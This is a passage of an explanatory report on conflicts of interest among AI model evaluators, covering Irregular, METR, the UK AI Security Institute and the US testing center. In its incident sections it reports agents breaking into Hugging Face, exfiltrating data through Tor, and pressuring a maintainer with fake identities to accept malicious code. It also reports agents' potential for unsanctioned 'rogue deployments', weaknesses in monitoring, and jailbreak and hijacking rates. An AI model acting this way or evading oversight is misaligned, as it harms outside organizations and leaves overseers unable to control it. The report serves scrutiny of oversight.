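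Security experts found the postmortem uninformative. Irregular gave no total number of incidents, using words such as "several" and "a handful" instead. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", partly because it lacked dates and any criteria for checking the promised improvements. A fuller account was possible, since the UK AI Security Institute had recently reported the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection for misbehavior in its own tests.

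The postmortem also conflicts with the account of a client, Anthropic. Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", in which a fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, but Anthropic had already described three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular's account makes the problem sound like an unlucky choice of name, when the more general fault was the open connection.

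### Did Irregular's results favor its clients?

No public evidence shows that Irregular softened a test result for a paying client. Its mistake embarrassed its customers and harmed outsiders, and neither company had an obvious way to gain from it.

The open connection could still have made some scores less accurate. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and one stray run in 10,000 can change a model's success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But Irregular's figure covers only incidents. A model might also have used the connection without harming anyone, for instance to look up a technique, and that could make it appear more capable than it would be offline.

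Irregular also wrote that the incident it examined revealed nothing particularly notable about the behavior of any specific model. This suited its customers because it attributed the problem to the test setup. Anthropic took a similar view in July, but after a longer investigation it had concluded by September that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Irregular's postmortem did not discuss in detail the incident that concerned Anthropic most. Irregular's more comforting view may have come from commercial interest or from a less thorough investigation. Anthropic initially made the same mistake, which suggests that a less thorough investigation is enough to explain it.

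A firm that tests a model it helped to train faces a self-review threat, and this tie deserves more attention than it has received. Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Globes that the company is also improving models' defensive abilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer" (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026). A Google executive called Irregular "our training partner". The threat would be serious if the same staff helped train and test the same model, and much smaller if separate teams worked for different clients.

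### Why clients did not punish Irregular

In theory, an evaluator that performs badly should lose business. Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. Nevo has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also said publicly that it looked forward to continuing the partnership. On September 23, Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. The round was not final, and Irregular did not respond to the newspaper's questions about it.

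One of the reported lead investors, Thrive Capital, is also a major investor in OpenAI. If the deal goes through, Thrive will be one of Irregular's owners, while OpenAI is one of its customers. Readers of Irregular's reports on OpenAI would then have another reason to ask who can see and change them before publication, even if no one interferes with the tests.

The clients may have had good reasons to stay. They shared some of the blame, they had few alternatives with comparable experience, and a supplier that has just had a serious accident may be unusually careful. A source told Semafor that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests. Anthropic set new requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and arranged for METR to investigate the incidents.

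Still, clients have little reason to enforce prompt disclosure, because late disclosure does not hurt them much and can even help them. The harm falls on the organizations whose systems the models entered and on officials who have to make decisions with incomplete information, and neither group is a customer that can switch to another evaluator.

### The case for paid evaluation

Defenders of paid work argue that it supplies testing that would otherwise not happen. Anthropic says outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied environments and scenarios than it could build alone. According to Globes, Irregular's service saves AI companies from needing hundreds of security staff to test models by hand. A specialist that works for several developers can also use what it learns from one developer's model to test another's, which a developer's own team cannot do.

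Speed also matters, because a developer about to release a model can act on results that arrive in three days, while a more thorough report three months later may describe a model the developer has already replaced. Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations on several models within 48 to 72 hours. Few donors would pay to keep a team on call all year for such work, but customers who expect to release many models have a reason to.

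The summer's incidents exposed a drawback of this advantage. According to Irregular, the tests produce so much data that people cannot review it all, and the incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Clients paid for fast results on a large scale, and nobody read enough of the records to notice that some of the targets were real. A slower evaluator with fewer runs might have caught the problem sooner, but it would have missed behavior that appears only once in thousands of attempts.

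Epoch AI also prefers partners that make important decisions about AI, because they can tell it which questions matter and teach it things it does not know. Its FrontierMath benchmark needed mathematicians to write and check hundreds of original problems. The donations Epoch lists include only $70,000 specifically for improving the benchmark, and that donation is dated March 2025, after OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath. Epoch could have spent some of its general funding on the problems instead of using OpenAI's money, but that would have left less for its other research.

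The claim that donors cannot pay for evaluation at scale is weaker than it used to be. METR received $71 million in donation commitments over six months, close to the $80 million that Irregular raised from investors in 2025. METR is only one nonprofit, and it does not offer the same service as Irregular. But the comparison suggests that donors can fund a large evaluator when they want to, and that evaluators without such donors have a stronger case for charging fees.

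Access is the least convincing reason to prefer paid work, because a company can grant an outsider access without becoming its customer. Companies give their contractors unreleased models with the safeguards turned off, which outsiders could not get on their own. But they have also given such access to the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's agreement with METR covers confidential records and interviews with staff.

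## Can an evaluator that takes no company money still depend on the company?

METR takes no fees or donations from AI companies, but it can examine only the models and records they agree to share. Relying on a company's continued goodwill for models, data or staff time is called access dependence. METR is a useful case because it has worked with most of the large developers and published many of the terms of that work.

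### Why criticism has a cost without a fee

Outside evaluation of frontier models in the United States is still mostly voluntary. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers examine the evidence, but Platformer pointed out that nothing required the company to publish so much detail. A company that takes part can usually decide which models and records the evaluator sees, which questions are in scope and how long the work lasts. After reading the report, the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

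An evaluator knows while writing that criticism could end its access to the company. Suppose it hopes to assess the company ten more times and thinks one harsh paragraph would raise the chance of being shut out by 15 percentage points. It would then expect to lose an average of one and a half future assessments by including that paragraph. This expectation can influence what it writes even if nobody at the company makes a threat, and even if the evaluator is wrong about the risk.

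Good motives don't remove the pressure of depending on a company for access. An evaluator that wants to inform the public can't do so without access, so it may feel this pressure more than a firm that could find another client. Refusing payment doesn't help much either. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, while METR declines fees, but both organizations need access from the same companies.

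Companies also need evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company that dropped METR after a critical report would face awkward questions, but it could keep its pledge by hiring a less critical evaluator. METR can't replace OpenAI with another company. Only four companies took part in METR's broadest assessment, so losing one would have cut its coverage by a quarter.

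### From private pilots to a public report

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. OpenAI did not let the team train GPT-4 further to draw out hidden abilities or test the version it released. METR later objected to people calling this work auditing. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight and that nobody had formally expected to affect release decisions.

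By 2025 METR was publishing more, but sometimes only with a company's permission. That October it published a summary of its review of experiments OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download and modify. The experiments were meant to show whether a malicious user could retrain the model to exceed OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which kinds were in scope. METR (2025) wrote in a note on independence that its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to review and approve the post.

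OpenAI also had material removed from METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the omissions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but an official can at least use the list to ask OpenAI for the missing material.

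Companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

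In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw for any reason until it approved its confidential information for publication, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Undisclosed withdrawals can make an industry look safer than it is. If five companies had 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 serious incidents, the average would be 5. If the company with 13 withdrew, the average would fall to 3, and readers would not know that a company was missing. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, but the terms would have hidden it. For instance, xAI's absence from the report doesn't show whether it declined, withdrew or was never invited.

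METR's staff rules also make refusals of access hard to see. Its confidentiality policy, as described in February 2026, warns employees that confirming they *don't* have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. Employees must also base any comments about AI companies only on public information. These rules protect secrets such as the existence of an unreleased model, but an official who informally asks a METR researcher about a company may hear much less than the researcher knows.

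METR acknowledged that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" affected the report. This need was one reason it offered the option to leave silently, and it also made METR slower to challenge redactions. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies.

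Leaving out poorly supported claims is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to governments, because a regulator with few inspectors needs to know which company to visit first. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in was a harder test, because OpenAI was in the middle of a public crisis. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

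| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Dates in scope | June 26 to July 13; almost everything the researchers read dated from July 7 or later |
| Questions | Seven specific questions about the agents' behavior |
| Out of scope | Earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |
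| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

OpenAI planned a two-day visit. After the researchers raised questions about how it had put together the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. When they pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted them to understand the incident, at least within the agreed scope. But OpenAI could have ended the investigation after two days, and METR would then have had to publish weaker findings or none.

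The scope of the investigation matters more than the number of days. It could show the public what the agents did in roughly one week of July, but it could not establish whether similar behavior had occurred before or whether OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat was adequate. The researchers also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before publication. An official deciding whether OpenAI had its systems under control would have needed all of this.

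METR could have paid for the $400,000 of credits itself, since that is under 1 percent of the donations pledged to it earlier that year. Doing without OpenAI's other help would have been harder. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and gave much of the work to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI let them run its models at unusually high speed for this. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on these agents could weaken the investigation.

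METR states on the first page of its report that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text. This is useful because METR would have had to qualify the statement if OpenAI had removed something METR considered important and the two could not agree on how to describe the gap. But the statement doesn't cover the changes METR made to the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and readers can't see what the earlier draft emphasized. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had over 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest, so readers have to accept its interpretation of them.

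METR admits in a footnote that the researchers knew while working that they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator can therefore worry about the whole industry's willingness to cooperate, as well as its own next invitation, so even one with no plans to return to OpenAI could feel the same pressure.

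OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called the researchers' forthcoming report "independent". Some readers rejected that word because OpenAI had controlled the scope, could remove text and could deny METR access next time. Others replied that a limited investigation was much better than having only OpenAI's account. The researchers' report is valuable, since they published the investigation's limits and readers can allow for them. But the critics are right that it shouldn't be called "independent", because people who hear only that "independent researchers investigated" will assume a much broader inquiry.

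### Working inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

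This should make it harder for a company to mislead an evaluator by choosing what to show, but it also makes the evaluator's daily work more dependent on the company. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they examine. METR could survive without Anthropic, but a team that uses Anthropic's computers and offices can't continue its work there if Anthropic asks it to leave.

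Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The comparison does fail there, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. But METR's lack of power mainly limits what it can do if Anthropic ignores its findings, and doesn't make those findings wrong.

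OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program provides less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to provide.

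Apollo's terms are more specific about publication. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for what Apollo learns in conversation is stricter. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

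This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings. But staff often know about problems that nobody has written down, and those are the problems an embedded evaluator is best placed to discover. The right to report a refusal is therefore valuable. If a report listed several refusals, officials would know where to look next.

### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

Evaluators and AI company staff often know each other socially. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Curi (2026) reports in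 *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

Such ties can make an evaluator too ready to accept a friend's explanation. They can also help, because people are more likely to report a problem to someone they trust. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. The words "where possible" give METR considerable discretion over when to replace a person and when only to disclose the conflict.

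Staff also move between evaluators and AI companies. METR refuses donations from OpenAI employees but can hire them after they leave. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, a disclosure standard that some evaluators use. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company under assessment or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or hope to start one soon. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

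Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties the question misses. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, then coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. A third evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's assessment of the company, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

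The job talks are the most worrying of these because a prospective employer can decide whether to make an offer and how much to pay. A former employer can no longer promote or dismiss anyone, though a former employee may still own its shares. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as the source, so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them. Disclosure lets readers treat the assessment with more caution, but replacing the evaluator would have removed the conflict. None of the three examples shows that anyone changed a finding.

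Evaluators can also have ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four new assessors, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, one of Goodfire's owners could gain from a report that embarrasses OpenAI. Goodfire also has a reason to please OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to reporting that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. These interests could bias Goodfire in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles technical consulting more than public oversight.

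Excluding everyone with such ties would shrink an already small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people test the safety of frontier models full-time. If there are 300, and 40 percent of them have recently worked for a frontier company, own shares in one or live with someone who works there, excluding them would leave 180 people to cover biology, hacking, model behavior and every other subject. It would also remove many of those who can tell when a company's explanation doesn't make sense.

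A narrower rule could bar people only from assessing companies they have ties to. This would keep more experts, but a former OpenAI engineer with OpenAI shares could then assess Anthropic and benefit from a harsh report. Another option is to limit the role of people with ties. Bak-Coleman describes a rule two American heart associations use when writing medical guidelines that lets panelists with a relevant company tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations their tie affects. In an AI evaluation, a former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's records while others decide what to conclude from them. This works only if the team has enough people without ties to make the decision.

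### Do these evaluations mainly serve the companies?

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligent AI believe that voluntary evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that donors and taxpayers pay for testing that companies would otherwise have to fund, and that the companies then cite this testing as evidence that they are responsible. Without a law against releasing dangerous models, a company can still release a model after a worrying result. They also object that evaluators put the burden on outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when its developer should have to show that it is safe.

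The claim about the burden of proof fits a simple test of a model's abilities better than it fits METR's recent reviews. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had to make the case for safety, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that it had not adequately supported this claim. This criticism is milder than saying that the risk was high, but it is still unfavorable to Anthropic.

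METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ. It also said it expected Anthropic to revise its public report. Publishing both versions is a good safeguard because readers can see how METR's opinion changed. The Hugging Face investigation had no comparable safeguard.

METR published several other findings in 2026 that companies had reason to dislike:

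| Month | Companies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | A three-week test of its systems for monitoring internal AI agents found several new vulnerabilities |
| May | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission |
| August | OpenAI | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
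| October | OpenAI | A three-week test of its monitoring found a number of new vulnerabilities |

The Decoder notes that METR's May report also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents had clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

These findings are strong evidence that METR doesn't publish only what companies like, but some of them also helped the companies, which want to know about holes in their monitoring before an attacker or one of their own models finds them. The Hugging Face report is a better test, because it gave OpenAI's critics new material. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI cited the report when they called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies. METR's president also testified about the incident to the US Senate in September.

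So far, METR has not visibly lost access because of its criticism. OpenAI still worked with METR on the monitoring test published in October and planned two more assessments in November. Anthropic brought METR into its offices five months after the critical review. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny at the time, and dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad. They might act differently when fewer people are watching. The published record also doesn't show criticisms that METR softened or left out, although METR has said that its relationships affected some decisions about what to soften or omit.

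The campaigners' point about the law is stronger, though weaker than it used to be. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and those audits will need people who already know how to examine frontier models. Voluntary work has trained some of them. But METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using its models when METR found the safety case inadequate, or to extend the Hugging Face investigation to the incidents that OpenAI had excluded. The law could give both powers to an agency of the kind Arnold and Llerena want.

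## Are government evaluators more independent?

Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test frontier models, so these institutes don't depend on donors, investors, or fees from the companies they examine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has argued that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, even in choosing which risks to test for.

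Public funding makes an evaluator more independent of AI companies but dependent on a government. Epoch AI gets most of its money from one foundation, and a government institute usually relies on its parent department in a similar way. Unlike a foundation, a government also promotes domestic industry, competes with other states and sometimes has disputes with the companies whose models its institute tests.

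Public funding isn't always generous either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. In six months, METR's donors pledged seven times the American center's annual budget. At the $460,000 per employee that AVERI budgets, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $80 million for about 170. These headcounts are rough, since government salaries and computing costs differ from AVERI's.

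OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. OpenAI may simply want competent testers, but an examiner is in an awkward position when a company it examines lobbies to increase the examiner's budget.

### AISI reports on its own failed test

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The major developers give it access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. AISI therefore has the same reason as METR to worry about losing access. In August 2026 it had to decide how much to publish about an incident that embarrassed it and two of those developers.

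AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge on each of two simulated computer networks to compare the networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. One agent had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the first unsanctioned actions on July 25.

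AISI's figures give this breakdown, assuming that each run used one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent, but these rates are a poor guide to how the models compare. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so one bad run could lead to others.

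AISI published all this a week after the discovery, whereas Irregular, a paid tester, never gave a total for its own incidents. AISI also listed its own mistakes. It had misconfigured some prompts so that agents wrongly believed they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. These disclosures are good evidence that AISI will publish findings that make it look bad.

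Still, AISI would have had difficulty keeping the incident secret, because it had to tell GitHub and the people the agents had contacted, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents days earlier. AISI also described the behavior as what it exists to uncover. That gives AISI too much credit, because the test was meant to compare two networks and general security monitoring caught the problem. Anthropic's public reply was mild, calling for a broader conversation about safe evaluation and looking forward to learning more from AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*.

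AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review of AISI, and that the two were still working out the scope. But AISI is one of METR's donors, so it would be funding its reviewer and helping to decide what the review covers. The grant may be too small to matter, and few other organizations have the skills to do the review, but METR should state the amount in any report it publishes.

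### The American center's evaluation of DeepSeek

The British and US governments both took the word "safety" out of their AI institutes' names in 2025. The British institute replaced it with "security" in February. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. A few days earlier he had said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

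Some observers thought little had changed, including MacKenzie, whose *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the center as continuing its core mission under a new name. Its official duties support both views. The center had been renamed again by October 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks. It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Even if its scientists are careful, a center with those duties isn't neutral between American companies and their foreign rivals.

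The clearest example is its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The main findings were:

- **Ability:** the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
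- **Cost:** one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
- **Jailbreaking:** the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
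- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

There is a reasonable case that the evaluation served trade policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick used the results to promote American AI, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The propaganda test covered only Chinese government narratives, so it could not show whether American models repeat other governments' claims. The cost result also depends on a single American model.

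But the gap in jailbreaking is too large for a slightly unfair choice of questions to explain. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders can repeat the public benchmarks, though not the private ones. The propaganda test is also useful to a buyer worried about Chinese censorship. The evaluation is therefore decent evidence that these DeepSeek models had weaker safeguards than the American ones. It can't support Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general, because the center tested one developer from one country.

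### What the center may publish

In June 2026, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter that asked the White House to let the center publish where possible and praised its work on DeepSeek (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

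ABC News overstated the case in November when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's publication list shows that the center has since released an assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, conducted jointly with AISI, and another of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It has also published guidance on handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

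All the named models on the list that the center has assessed since its 2025 renaming are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each assessment may be accurate, but together they can mislead readers. Suppose the center tested five American and five Chinese models and found serious flaws in two from each country. If it published only the Chinese results, readers would learn about the two flawed Chinese models and might conclude that the American models had no serious flaws.

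The center has legitimate reasons to hold back results on American models, such as protecting trade secrets and giving developers time to fix weaknesses. The executive order also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share certain classified assessments with developers and researchers. But the center could, without helping an attacker, publish a short summary of which models it had tested and whether it had found serious problems.

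The center may be withholding some findings about Chinese models too. Khanna (2026), writing to Lutnick as the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in these models. If the reports are correct, they suggest that officials' current priorities determine what the center publishes, even when the findings would make China look bad. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to track a risk over several years.

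### Three leaders in four months

The center's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director on a Monday and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), quoting The Washington Post, attributes his departure to White House concern about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the Commerce Department's milder explanation that it had decided to go in a different direction.

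If the Post's account is right, the White House was more worried about a connection to a political opponent than about a conflict of interest. A government could reasonably bar someone who has just left a company from leading the body that tests its models, but such a rule would also have covered OpenAI and would normally apply before the person started the job.

Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to CyberScoop. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings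 to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, since an evaluator may gain influence by telling officials what they want to hear.

### The unpublished testing framework

The June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would share new models with the government before release. Just Security points out that the order creates no mandatory licensing and cites no law that would allow it. The administration finished the framework around the end of July, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not been released.

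Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full, including the seven-page framework. The nonprofit had also asked for records identifying the program's "trusted partners" and its legal authority.

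Secrecy makes sense for test questions and some danger thresholds, but publishing the program's legal basis seems unlikely to help anyone cheat on a test. The lawsuit forced the government to at least list what it was withholding, which a private evaluator wouldn't have had to do.

Writers with different politics doubt that the program is really voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe it as licensing in practice, as does Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This view is well supported, since in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models until July 1, and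 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the action against Anthropic followed no formal testing process, and that its motive could have been safety or dislike of the company. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Lutnick signed the letter that led to the withdrawal. He also runs the department that houses the center. A critical report from the center could now give him grounds to restrict a company's products, and a favorable one could make restricting them harder. Staff who know this have a reason to consider the political effect of a finding, just as METR's staff have a reason to consider its effect on access.

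### How the two institutes compare

| Question | AISI (UK) | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the head? | Its parent department | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House |
| Who decides what it publishes? | AISI, within its department | Administration officials, who reportedly ordered a pause |
| Is access a legal right? | No | No, but the government has other ways to press companies |
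| Does the state have a stake in the result? | Some, as a host to AI companies | A large one, in trade, security and rivalry with China |

Each institute sits inside a department whose leaders can change the institute's priorities. AISI has a better record on disclosure mainly because of how the British government has chosen to treat it, and a later minister could order a pause like the American one. The UK also has its own interests. For example, ministers who want AI companies to invest might not welcome a harsh finding about models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

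Neither institute can require access to a model, whereas the European Commission has legal powers to evaluate one. In the US, companies' fear of export controls may produce much of the same cooperation. But a company that cooperates out of fear can't easily tell which demands are lawful, and the public can't tell whether the government treats its favorites and opponents alike. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any checkpoint for new models will eventually become a political tool, even if its designers mean well.

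Joint testing offers some protection, because a result is harder to suppress when two governments have it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting hacking operations, and AISI's participation makes that finding more credible than a report from the American center alone. But the protection is limited because the two countries are allies and both are wary of China. Joint testing would be more useful for an American model, because the two governments' commercial interests would differ more.

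## How do funders and convictions shape AI policy organizations?

Testing firms measure particular models, and other testers can sometimes check their results. Think tanks instead publish arguments about what governments should do, so a funder can influence their work without altering a sentence. The funder can choose which topics to pay for, help to hire people with a certain outlook, or keep an option in front of officials until it seems normal. Congress might then receive ten careful proposals for licensing AI developers and only one for leaving them alone, even if every author is sincere.

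### Earlier evidence from Washington think tanks

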